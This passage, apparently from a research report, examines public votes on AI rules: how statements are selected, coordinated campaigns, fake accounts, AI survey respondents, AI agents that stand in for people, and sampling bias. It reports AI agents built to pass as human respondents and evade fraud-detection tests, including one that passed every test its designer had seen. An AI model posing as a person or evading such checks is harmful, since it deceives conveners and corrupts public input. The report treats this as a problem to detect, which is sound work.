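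Hafid and colleagues compared several methods of selecting statements from American discussions about protests. On the two most controversial questions, selecting the statements with the most approvals left at least as many people with no statement they approved of as selecting at random did. Selecting statements by their support in the political group that liked them least did better, but usually not as well as methods designed for fair representation. No method was best at everything. The test grouped people by their stated politics, so it doesn't show how Polis's own groups and score would have performed.

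A language model can also write new statements instead of choosing from those that participants submitted. In *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), 100 Americans described their views on abortion policy. A model wrote a statement that it predicted 20 of them would rate highly. The software set those 20 people aside and repeated the process with the rest until there were five statements. The researchers then surveyed another 100 people and assigned 20 to each statement. Of these 100, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one felt less than "well" represented.

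That is an impressive result on such a divisive subject, but its standard differs from Polis's, because each person needed to like only one of the five statements and could have hated the other four. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) mentions a later pilot on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, which also produced five statements. A developer would learn from such a list the main positions and roughly how many people hold each. If the positions conflict, it would still have to decide which one its chatbot should follow.

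Boehmer and colleagues also show that a list with one statement for each of two opposing views would make them look equally common, even if nine people held one view and only one person held the other. Their method gives each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it, within a word limit that the convener sets. It outperformed four alternatives on both satisfaction and proportionality in tests that included data from a Polis conversation. But it relies on a language model to predict what people would accept, whereas Polis records people's votes on the exact wording. A convener can combine the two by putting the model's statements to a vote.

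*The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) makes the most direct comparison with Polis. In a randomised trial, a nationally representative sample judged how well summaries of a discussion represented their concerns. The summaries came from Polis's current method, a social choice method, and a method that avoids contradictions within each perspective. The social choice summary consistently did better than Polis's. This is good evidence for using social choice methods when a convener wants to report the full range of opinion. But the trial measured whether people felt represented by a summary, so it doesn't show which method would better help a developer find a single rule that opposed groups would both accept.

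## Organised campaigns, fake accounts and AI stand-ins

A vote count is hard to interpret unless the votes come from separate people giving their own views. This can go wrong in three ways:

- An organisation asks its supporters to vote for a particular statement. They are real people and may well mean it, but they came because of how they would vote.
- One person votes many times, on several devices or under other people's names.
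- Software casts votes while posing as people.

### What 300 coordinated voters can change

Suppose 40% of ordinary participants agree that "A chatbot should never give medical advice", and a campaign adds 300 votes that all agree. If there are 1,000 votes in total, 280 of the other 700 also agree, which brings the total to 580, or 58%. If there are 30,000 votes in total, 11,880 of the other 29,700 also agree, and support rises only to 40.6%. The results are the same whether the 300 votes come from members of a charity or from one person with 300 accounts.

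High turnout gives less protection when participants see only a few statements. Make.org's average participant voted on about 2% of the proposals. If ordinary participants in the vote of 30,000 did the same, only about 594 would vote on the medical rule, while all 300 campaigners could keep voting until they reached it.

| Total participants | Support if everyone votes on the rule | Support if 2% of ordinary participants and all 300 campaigners do |
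|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 58% | 97% |
| 30,000 | 40.6% | 60% |

Group-aware consensus makes it harder for a campaign to push a rule through, because the campaigners can't raise support in the other opinion groups. But it can make blocking a rule much easier. A rule with 80% support in each of two groups scores 0.64. If 300 people vote against it and Polis puts them in a group of their own, the score falls to about 0.002, however many people are in the other groups. If the two original groups had about 15,000 people each and Polis added the 300 to one of them, the score would barely move.

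*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar weakness in the system that X uses to add corrections to posts. Community Notes publishes a correction only if it gets helpful ratings from people who usually disagree with each other. The researchers ran the system's code on simulated ratings from 10,750 people. When about 12% of the raters consistently marked down corrections they thought were helpful, the system published no helpful corrections at all. It filters out raters who often disagree with the final outcome, but at that point there were enough bad raters to change the outcome, so the filter stopped catching them.

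The simulated system was unreliable even when every rater was honest, typically failing to publish more than 40% of helpful corrections. It also uses a different formula from Polis, so the 12% threshold doesn't apply to Polis.

### Cases from public consultations

In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, and that a broadband industry campaign had paid for millions of them (Axios, *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments*, 2021). One college student apparently submitted another 7.7 million (The Daily Beast, *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*). The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew their contractors were committing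 fraud, and three contractors agreed to pay $4.4 million (Next TV, *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*).

In June 2025, the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them through a platform called CiviClick. Staff asked a small number of the supposed senders whether the messages were theirs. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it (Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*). Even if those five were a random sample, the share of false emails could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

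It is also unclear whether AI wrote the emails or whether the emails changed the result. CiviClick calls itself AI-powered but denies using AI in this campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). Agency insiders said the emails almost certainly influenced the board, but a federal prosecutor had also warned the board that the fees would face a legal challenge.

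Research surveys with public links have had similar problems. One online survey received 13 responses in six months, all apparently genuine. Then someone posted the link on social media, and more than 2,000 arrived in a day (*Attack of the bots*). *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* reviewed 13 studies in which between 13% and 97% of responses were fraudulent, with a pooled figure of 61%. The pooled figure probably overstates the typical rate, because researchers who find a lot of fraud are more likely to write about it.

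### AI systems that answer surveys

Illogical or repeated answers often exposed older bots. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that gave coherent answers and evaded detection 99.8% of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. This showed that AI systems could pass as human survey respondents, but not that the practice was common.

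Two studies in 2026 tried to measure how common AI-completed survey responses are. In one, researchers led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as AI-generated. On a thirteenth platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, they flagged about 16% of 400 responses. In a test, their detector had correctly labelled all 125 AI-completed surveys and all 124 human ones. But Prolific paid for the study and has a stake in the result, and Westwood objected that nobody outside the company can check the detector (Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026)).

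In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that flagged many agents and few people, then used them on seven platforms.

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
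| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

Some of these failures may come from people who pasted in text or looked up answers, and most platforms supplied only about 100 respondents. Still, both studies found few suspicious responses on Prolific and by far the most on Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers in July 2026. A convener who buys a recruited sample should therefore choose the platform carefully.

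The five tests caught every fully autonomous agent whose designer didn't know what the tests were, but never caught the agent whose designer had full access to them. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Nobody would use it to earn money, but a company with a stake in the result might think 300 votes were worth the cost of just under $1,900. The company would still need 300 accounts, and Zhang and colleagues found that the better platforms' enrolment checks make it hard to run many agents at once.

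AI respondents can distort the results of questions about AI in particular. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, and responses that failed the tests averaged 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those that passed. Removing the failed responses from the Mechanical Turk data lowered its average from 2.33 to 1.22, close to the in-person average.

Detection may be harder in votes than in surveys, because the most effective of the five tests relied on how respondents typed, and most participants on Polis and All Our Ideas only click.

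### Which defences work

*Identity checks* are the most direct way to stop one person voting under several identities. For a recruited or random sample, the convener can send each person a link that works only once. In an open vote, the convener would have to check participants against a register. But registers leave people out, and some people's safety depends on staying off them. A vote on whether chatbots should report users to the police, for example, might miss undocumented migrants, who have a strong interest in the answer.

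CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software, exclude fewer people but are less reliable. *Digital Deception* describes a survey in which more than 75% of entries were fraudulent until the researchers added a CAPTCHA, after which they found no more signs of automation. Yet bots corrupted a survey of people with long COVID even though it had used a CAPTCHA from its launch (*Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses*).

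Random pairs make a wiki survey harder to rig, as Salganik and Levy point out, because someone who wants to promote an idea has to wait for it to appear. New York's survey ended with 269 ideas, so each would appear in about one of every 135 random pairs. The average idea appeared in about 200 contests. One person trying to raise such an idea's score on the website from 50 to 67 would have to give it 100 extra wins, which would take about 13,500 clicks. That would deter most individuals. But 300 supporters would need only 45 clicks each, about twice the New York average, and software could make all the clicks automatically.

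*Limits on votes* would stop anyone from clicking 13,500 times, provided they couldn't return under another identity. But limits also discard genuine answers. Salganik and Levy estimate that Wikipedia would have lost about 95% of its edits if it had accepted exactly ten from each editor. A convener can instead accept every vote and give each participant equal weight in the analysis.

*Anomaly checks* look for signs like very fast completion, activity at odd hours, repeated text and suspicious locations, all of which appear in *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys*. They would easily have caught the 2,000 responses in a day. But a newspaper article or a charity's newsletter can also bring a sudden rush of people who vote alike, so a convener should treat a rush as a reason to investigate, perhaps by contacting a random sample of voters. If nearly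 everyone contacted replied, about 100 replies would be enough to estimate the share of false votes to within ten percentage points.

*Publishing the votes* lets outsiders find problems that the convener missed. Truong and colleagues could test Community Notes because X publishes its code, whereas Meta and TikTok don't publish the code for their versions. But conveners need to remove personal details, since a long row of votes next to someone's age and town could identify them.

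Publishing the detection tests is riskier, as the agent that passed all of them showed. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests regularly so nobody can prepare for them. A convener could avoid the objection to Prolific's detector by keeping the tests private during the vote and describing them afterwards.

### When campaigning is legitimate

These defences aren't meant to stop real people from voting once each because a campaign asked them to. Unions, churches and patient groups mobilise voters in every election, and few people consider it cheating. Matt Klink, the consultant behind the emails in Southern California, defended his campaign by saying that the agency had failed to tell residents what the rules would cost, and that he had made it easy for them to speak up. Conveners often want mobilisation too, as Make.org did when it asked participants to spread the word.

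The strongest objection to mobilisation depends on how the convener will use the result. If a developer wants to estimate how many people would ban AI medical advice, 300 recruited supporters will distort the estimate even if they are all sincere. But a patients' charity that brings in 300 members helps if the developer wants to hear from people whom a rule would harm. The convener can serve both purposes by giving each organisation its own link and reporting the result with and without the votes cast through those links.

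Using someone's name without permission is an abuse whatever the purpose. A bill that California's legislature passed in August 2026 takes a similar position, prohibiting anyone from knowingly using AI to make it look as if a real person has contacted a government agency. It also lets agencies treat messages from bots differently from those sent by humans. People may still use a chatbot to improve their own letters, provided they don't send more than an ordinary person would.

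### AI agents that speak for people

Some researchers want AI systems to openly represent people who lack the time or technical knowledge to take part in public decisions themselves. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in November 2026, reports the largest test of this idea with human participants. A *pluralistic agent* interviews a person, then argues for their preferences in a discussion with other people's agents.

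The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender, race and politics, and analysed the answers of the 746 who passed an attention check. Each participant helped to divide a budget between four priorities in AI safety. On privacy, for example, these included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. They did this in three ways, in random order and on different topics:

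- In *direct discussion*, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other people.
- With *pluralistic agents*, an agent interviewed the participant and took their place in the debate.
- With a *single AI*, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without a debate.

Participants preferred to take part themselves. On a ten-point scale, they rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1.

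Anthis and colleagues report that pluralistic agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. This matches the results of the questionnaire participants completed after each process. Direct discussion scored 0.38 standard deviations above the single AI and pluralistic agents scored 0.26 above it, and 0.26 is 68% of 0.38. Their 82% figure is the same calculation for how fair participants found the procedure. The agents recovered less of the gap on the study's other measures of satisfaction, about 58% in participants' final comparison of the three processes and 40% in their ratings during the discussions.

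These percentages measure how people felt about the process, not whether an agent chose what its person would have chosen. Participants did generally agree that their agents had represented them accurately. The comparison also leaves out discussion between humans, since everyone else in the direct discussion was an AI. Participants split evenly when asked whether they would prefer agents or a discussion with other people.

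In a separate experiment, agents held 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people. The researchers measured each agent's influence by how closely the group's final budget matched what its simulated person wanted. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state the exact budget they wanted. Exaggerating the figures worked less well than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did those running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

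People who know how to instruct an agent could therefore gain an advantage, much as heavy voters can on Polis. Most of the human participants (80%) were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. The researchers suggest letting each agent speak up to a set number of times, such as ten, without a fixed speaking order, but they haven't tested this.

AI agents may also agree too easily. When Anthis and colleagues first had agents write rules for groups of AI systems, the agents already agreed, so all 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest point the software allowed. The researchers switched to budgets to create some disagreement.

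On the public website Habermolt, agents write opinions and rank statements for their users, who can correct them later. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of opinions on the same topic, using a measure on which identical texts score 1. Average similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from what they remembered about their users, and 0.649 when the agent had interviewed the user about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the exact gap is uncertain. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. If the language model supplies much of each opinion, a convener gets fewer than 54 separate views from 54 agents, even though each agent's user is a real person.

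### Predicted votes and real ones

A convener could also use AI to predict how absent people would have voted. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) gave language models information about real voters, including their politics and priorities, and compared the predicted votes with the real ones. The match was 84.5% in US presidential elections. It was 5.68% in a Swiss city's vote on which of many projects to fund with part of its budget, and 28% in a survey held beforehand. Two-way elections are easier to predict because random guessing gets half of the votes right and many people always vote for the same party. A vote on dozens of statements about AI is more like the Swiss vote.

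The predicted overall results were much more accurate than the individual predictions, because some errors cancelled out. Majumdar and colleagues also removed the votes of people with traits typical of non-voters, such as low digital skills, and replaced them with predictions. The predictions brought the result closer to the original. However, all of these people had voted, and real non-voters may differ from them. The models were also much weaker than today's; the best was GPT-4o mini.

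More information about each person may help less than expected. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with AI "twins" built from their earlier survey answers, across 19 studies and 164 outcomes. The twins were no more accurate than AI models given only each person's demographic traits, and did worse on political questions. They were better at predicting people who were educated, well off and politically moderate. People with little schooling are among those most often missing from online votes, so the predictions are likely to be least accurate for the people whose views a convener most needs to predict.

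Bias can also affect statements that AI writes for a whole group. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) used agents based on the records of Swiss members of parliament to write collective statements for their parties. The statements reflected the range of opinion within a party better than its press releases did, but the improvement was mostly for parties on the left and in the centre.

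Conveners can check for such gaps by hiding some real votes from the model and then comparing its predictions with those votes for each group. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, proposes a standard test of this kind for demographic groups, based on the organisation's international surveys. The test requires enough real answers from each group, so conveners can't use it to check predictions for people nobody has reached.

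## Measuring how far voters differ from everyone else

Even if every vote comes from a different real person, the people who vote may think differently from those who don't. High turnout usually doesn't solve this problem.

### Why more votes don't help

In a hypothetical country of 50 million people, exactly half support a rule for chatbots. An open vote on the rule draws 11,661 people, as many as took part in Make.org's consultation. If supporters are about twice as likely to vote as opponents, about two-thirds of the votes will be in favour, whether 1,000 people vote or a million. A larger turnout would reduce only the margin of error, which is less than one percentage point for 11,661 voters. A convener who reported that 66% of the country wants the rule, plus or minus one point, would overstate support by 16 points.

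Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for this kind of error:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between voting and holding the view. It is zero if supporters and opponents are equally likely to vote. The term f is the share of the population that voted, and σ is the spread of opinion (its standard deviation), which is 0.5 when people are evenly split on a yes-or-no question and smaller when most of them agree. The formula holds regardless of why people voted, but it assumes they answered truthfully.

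In the invented country, f is 11,661 ÷ 50,000,000, or about 0.00023, which makes the middle term 65.5. If the correlation is 0.005, the error is 0.005 × 65.5 × 0.5, or about 0.16. A random sample of nine people would typically have about the same error.

Because so few people vote, even a correlation of 0.005 means that supporters vote at about twice the rate of opponents, with about 31 in every 100,000 supporters voting compared with 16 in every 100,000 opponents. The low turnout also limits the correlation to a maximum of about 0.015, which would mean that every voter was a supporter.

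The same correlation implies a much smaller difference in behaviour when more people take part. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters in a large online survey about the 2016 US election. At that correlation, if 1% of eligible voters had answered polls, Trump's supporters would have been only about 10% less likely to respond than other people, and the polls would have been off by 2.5 points. Even so, those 2.3 million answers would have been no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. Conveners therefore shouldn't apply a correlation from one vote to another. It is easier to think about how much more likely supporters are than opponents to vote.

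### Vaccine surveys that missed by 14 and 17 points

Nobody can calculate the correlation from voting records alone, because the records contain only people who voted. The true answer has to come from another source. For COVID-19 vaccination, that source was the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which counted how many adults had received a first dose. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's count with three online surveys.

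| Survey | Typical number of responses | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was by far the most accurate, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

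For the two large surveys, Facebook invited a random sample of its users, and the Census Bureau contacted randomly chosen households for which it had a phone number or email address. People then selected themselves by deciding whether to answer. An open vote doesn't even start with a random sample, so there is no reason to expect it to do better.

Ipsos recruited the panel for the Axios-Ipsos survey by writing to random addresses, and gave tablets to members without internet access. The survey was accurate because of this recruitment, not because it was small. Bradley and colleagues also checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the official figure.

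Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, replied to an earlier version of the study in *Big data, big problems*. They agreed that their survey overestimated vaccination but said they had designed it to detect changes and compare places. By early May, its ranking of the states by vaccination rate had a 0.8 correlation with the official ranking. They calculated that by the summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as accurately. Bradley and colleagues found a similar correlation for May but a much weaker one for March (0.31), when vaccination rates differed less between states. They also pointed out that the survey exaggerated how quickly vaccination was rising.

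A biased survey can therefore still produce a good ranking if the bias is about the same for everything it ranks. This is somewhat encouraging for open votes that rank ideas about AI, but less so than the vaccine data might suggest, because the Facebook survey asked the same question in every state, whereas each statement in a vote is a different question. If AI enthusiasts are more likely to vote, they will probably raise the score of a proposal to use AI in public services and lower the score of a proposal to stop using AI, which changes the order as well as the percentages.

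### What weighting can correct

The usual remedy is to weight the votes so that the voters match the population. Suppose men are 70% of the voters on a rule but half of the population.

| | Share of voters | Share of population | Support among voters | Support in the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Women | 30% | 50% | 40% | 30% |

The raw result is 0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 40%, or 54%. The convener then weights each woman's vote as 1.67 votes and each man's as 0.71, which lowers the result to 50%. But true support is 45%, because women who didn't vote are less likely to support the rule than women who did. Weighting corrects for the shortage of women among voters, but not for this difference between women who vote and women who don't.

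Weighting can also make a result worse. If the women who voted were typical of all women, but 68% of all men supported the rule, true support would be 54%. The raw result would match that by luck, and weighting would move it four points away. A smaller drawback is that counting some people more than others gives chance more effect on the result. In this example, 1,000 weighted voters give about as much precision as 840 equally weighted ones.

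The vaccine surveys show that large errors can remain after weighting. The Facebook survey did not weight on education, and people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 points. That explains part of its error, since people without degrees were less likely to be vaccinated. But the Household Pulse survey weighted on both education and race and was still wrong by 14 points.

Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos survey using only age and gender, two of the main traits used to weight the Facebook survey. The error rose from one point to two. The Facebook survey's error at the time was 11 points, so most of the gap between the surveys came from who answered rather than from the weighting.

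Small groups are especially hard to measure. Tahaei and colleagues cite two sets of supposedly nationally representative British survey results on smoking among Bangladeshi women. One put the rate at 1% and the other at 6%. They also warn that discriminatory questions may drive away members of marginalised groups. Weighting would then give more influence to the few who answered, who may not be typical of their group.

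### The Xbox election polls

Weighting on many traits at once splits voters into groups so small that some may be empty. For example, if no women over 65 from a particular region voted, there are no votes from that group to weight. Statisticians often deal with this using *multilevel regression and poststratification* (MRP), which estimates opinion in each small group with a statistical model and then combines the estimates in proportion to each group's size in the population.

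The best-known success of this method came from a poll that resembled an open vote. In the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, anyone using Microsoft's Xbox games console could say how they would vote. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) analysed 750,148 responses from 345,858 people. The sample was 93% male and 65% under 30, while the electorate was 47% male and 19% under 30. The raw results pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

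The researchers asked participants for their sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. These answers can combine to form 176,256 groups, with an average of about two participants per group. For each group, the model combined the estimated effects of its traits. Its estimate for older female graduates in Ohio, for example, drew on the answers of other older people, women, graduates and Ohioans. The researchers then weighted each group by its share of the electorate in the 2008 exit polls.

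On the day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's share of the two-party vote was within 0.6 points of the actual result. Estimates for individual states were off by 2.5 points on average. Even for women aged 65 and over, a group one would not expect to reach easily through a games console, the estimate was within a point of the 2012 exit poll.

Wang and colleagues had several advantages that a vote on AI would lack. They knew how each participant had voted four years earlier, and most people vote for the same party again. They used exit polls of more than 100,000 people to work out how common each group was. Their sample was also large enough to include roughly 24,000 women, despite being 93% male. A sample this large provides enough people to estimate opinion in rare groups, but it doesn't make those people typical of their group.

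*Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) lists a strong relationship between the traits and the outcome as the first requirement for MRP. Party and past vote clearly meet this requirement for an election, but no trait in the census is likely to come close for a rule about whether chatbots may give medical advice. *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015), which discusses the Xbox polls, says that this kind of opt-in sampling "lacks a theoretical foundation" and that its margins of error have no clear statistical meaning. The Xbox researchers could show that their method had worked because an election followed, but a convener who models opinion on AI rules will normally have no such test.

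### Why interest in AI is hard to correct for

A vote on AI probably needs correcting for interest in AI more than for any other trait. Interest affects whether people open the link and may well affect what they think. But no census records it, so a convener who asks voters how interested they are has no reliable population figure to compare their answers with. People may also mean different things by "very interested".

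Chatbot use is easier to measure. In the earlier example about letting chatbots swear, 95% of voters had used a chatbot, compared with 60% of the population. Weighting on chatbot use would bring the result down from 54% to the correct 47%, but only if users who vote think like other users and non-users who vote think like other non-users. Non-users who vote on rules for chatbots are probably unusual.

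The correction would also depend on very few people. In a vote of 400, only 20 would be non-users, and each of their votes would count as eight. The margin of error would rise from about five points to about nine, almost entirely because of those 20 people.

The population figure can also be wrong. Rethink Priorities' *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public* used MRP on an online survey of 1,370 Americans in November 2024 and estimated that 47% of US adults had used a language model. It adjusted for age, sex, race, education, income, location and party, but not for interest in technology. If people who take online surveys are more likely to use chatbots than others of the same age and education, the estimate is too high. A convener who weighted an open vote to match that estimate would keep some of the bias the weighting was meant to remove.

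### Open votes and surveys on the same question

The best evidence of how far open votes on AI differ from public opinion would come from putting the same question to an open vote and a random sample at the same time. A limited search found no study that had done this, though some may exist.

The nearest comparison comes from Germany, where GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) compared two groups who joined the same research panel in 2023. One group of 1,768 had clicked on Facebook or Instagram advertisements, and the other 800 people came from a national random-sample survey. Regular ChatGPT use was twice as common in the advertisement group. Across all answers to the question about using ChatGPT, the two groups' percentages differed by an average of 37% in relative terms. The average relative difference was 15% for four statements about AI, such as that companies can easily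 misuse it.

For a statement that half of the random group agreed with, a 15% difference would be seven or eight percentage points. This suggests that self-selected people may differ more in how they use AI than in what they think of it. But there were only four statements, and none was a rule for a model to follow. The comparison group had also chosen to join a panel that collects data on people's online behaviour as well as their answers, so the gap with the general public could be larger. People who sign up for a panel after seeing an advertisement may also differ from those who follow a link to vote on AI.

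Other kinds of comparison leave the same gap. Martin and Venugopal could check speakers at council meetings against voter records, which list people's age and party but not their opinions on the matter under discussion. Bigman and Gray asked recruited samples questions similar to the Moral Machine's, but with different wording and options.

### Paid panels are self-selected too

Recruited samples often come from paid panels. Panel members don't choose the topic, which avoids the worst problem of an open vote, but they did choose to join the panel. *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels* (Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar, 2026) notes that general population surveys increasingly use such panels in place of random samples.

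*Who are the online panelists* (Legleye, Chauvet and colleagues, 2025) used an official French survey of 14,892 randomly selected respondents to study who joins online panels. Only 5.5% of people aged 15 and over had ever belonged to one, and 1.8% belonged to one at the time. Members used social networks more, posted more messages and expressed political opinions online more often than other internet users. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education, living standards and other traits, so the usual weighting would not remove them.

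People who had joined to earn money did not differ significantly from other members, though the groups were fairly small. Payment may bring in people with no particular interest in AI, but it doesn't seem to bring in people with typical online habits. The study did not cover AI rules, so it can't show the size of the resulting error. Conveners can narrow a panel further by screening its members, as Anthropic did in its 2023 exercise.

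Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* measured the accuracy of survey answers by comparing them with official statistics and other high-quality data on 28 topics, such as health and work. In 2021, Pew asked 29,937 Americans from six sources the same questions. Three of the sources were *opt-in* samples, whose members had signed up online or responded to advertisements. The other three were *probability-based* panels, which recruit by writing to random addresses. Pew weighted all six the same way.

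| Average error | Opt-in samples | Probability-based panels |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Adults aged 18 to 29 | 11.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Hispanic adults | 10.8 points | 3.6 points |

The figures for young and Hispanic adults cover 25 of the topics. Pew runs one of the probability-based panels and so has a stake in the result, but it used government statistics for comparison, and earlier studies had reached the same conclusion.

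Pew attributes much of the error in the opt-in samples to people who answered "yes" to almost anything. On average, 8% of respondents in these samples said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1 to 2% in the probability-based panels. Among young adults in the opt-in samples, the figure was 15%. Such people could seriously distort a vote on extreme rules. If 8% of participants agree with everything, a rule that 1% of the others support will appear to have about 9% support.

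Random recruitment can still produce an unrepresentative sample, because people who vote and volunteer are more likely to accept a mailed invitation to join a panel. All three probability-based panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by eight or nine points, whereas two of the opt-in samples were within one point. People who vote and volunteer may also have stronger views on how companies should behave. A probability-based panel is still the better, though imperfect, choice for estimating what the public thinks of an AI rule.

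### How a convener can check a result

A convener can't undo self-selection after a vote, but it can find out how much the result depends on it.

1. *Ask a random sample the same questions.* With about 400 replies, the margin of error is about five points, which is enough to expose a 16-point error. The convener can use the open vote to collect hundreds of ideas and choose the ten most promising, then use the sample to measure support for those ten. If it can't afford a sample, it can take a few questions from an existing survey, such as whether people have used a chatbot, and ask its voters the same ones.
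2. *Reweight the votes.* The convener should use every relevant trait it has recorded, including use of AI, and publish the results before and after. A large change is a warning that traits it didn't record may matter too. A small change is only mildly reassuring.
3. *Drop the heaviest voters.* In the earlier example of ten enthusiasts who cast half the votes, removing them would lower support for the rule from 60% to 40%. If everyone had voted on the rule, support would have been 44%, so this check shows how sensitive the result is but doesn't give the right answer. The Xbox polls had heavy participants too, with about 9% of people giving at least 20% of the responses.
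4. *Compare early voters with late ones.* A change during the vote may mean that people changed their minds or that different people arrived. *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2014) found that most of the apparent swings in the Xbox polls came from changes in who was answering. If the gap between early and late voters disappears after reweighting, the same thing has probably happened.
5. *State bounds.* The convener should say how far true support could be from the result under stated assumptions.

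The random sample is the most valuable of these checks, even though some invitees won't reply. A three-point bias does limited harm in a sample with a five-point margin of error, because the range will usually still include the true value, whereas the same bias puts the true value outside the range of an open vote that reports a one-point margin.

Borrowed questions are weaker evidence. They can show that voters are unusual, for example if voters use chatbots far more than the public does, but voters with similar chatbot use may still have unusual opinions. The same people may also be typical on one subject and not on another. Martin and Venugopal found that many more Californians spoke at council meetings when land use was on the agenda, and a vote on AI and jobs could similarly attract a different crowd from a vote on AI and privacy.

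Without further assumptions, bounds on public support are only useful when most of the population has voted. If 8,000 of a town's 10,000 residents vote and 60% of them agree with a rule, support among all residents is between 48%, if every non-voter disagrees, and 68%, if every non-voter agrees. With 11,661 voters out of 50 million, the same calculation gives a range from almost 0% to almost 100%.

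The convener then has to assume how likely supporters are to vote compared with other people. If this ratio is r and the share of votes in favour is s, true support is s ÷ (s + r × (1 − s)). In the invented country, s is 66%, so if supporters are anywhere from half as likely to twice as likely to vote, true support is between roughly 50% and 80%.

The convener can also calculate how much more likely one side would have to be to vote for the result to misrepresent the population. Make.org's most popular idea, monitoring the expansion of AI, had 86% support. If most of the population didn't support it, supporters would have to be more than six times as likely to vote as everyone else (86 ÷ 14). The proposal to stop using AI led by 49% to 39%. It would have no lead in the population if people who agreed with it were 26% more likely to vote than people who disagreed.

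## When an engaged minority can speak for others

A union's negotiators usually know and care more about pay than its members do. Few people think this disqualifies them from speaking for the members, who chose them and can replace them. The people in a pollster's random sample may be representative of the whole country and still have no right to decide anything for it. So an AI developer can't determine whether to listen to the people who took part in an open vote just by showing that they were unusual.

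### Resembling people and acting for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises several meanings of representation that the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished in 1967. *Descriptive* representatives resemble the people they stand for. *Formal* representatives are chosen through a procedure such as an election, and the people they represent can usually remove them. *Substantive* representatives act in other people's interests. A rich politician who wins an election in a poor district and serves it well represents its residents formally and substantively, but not descriptively.

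A sample recruited to match the census resembles the public, at least on the matched traits. Participants in an open vote usually can't claim that resemblance, and nobody elected them. They may still act in the interests of people who never heard of the vote, for example by proposing a rule that protects those people.

Most participants probably don't think of themselves as representing anyone. The philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that people become informal representatives when an audience treats them as speaking for a group, even if they don't know about it. Someone who agrees with a statement about privacy on Polis is giving her own opinion. If a developer then announces that "the public" wants more privacy, it has made her a representative without asking her or the public. Salkin notes that being treated this way can give a person influence, but it doesn't authorise her to speak for the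 group.

### Four arguments for listening to volunteers

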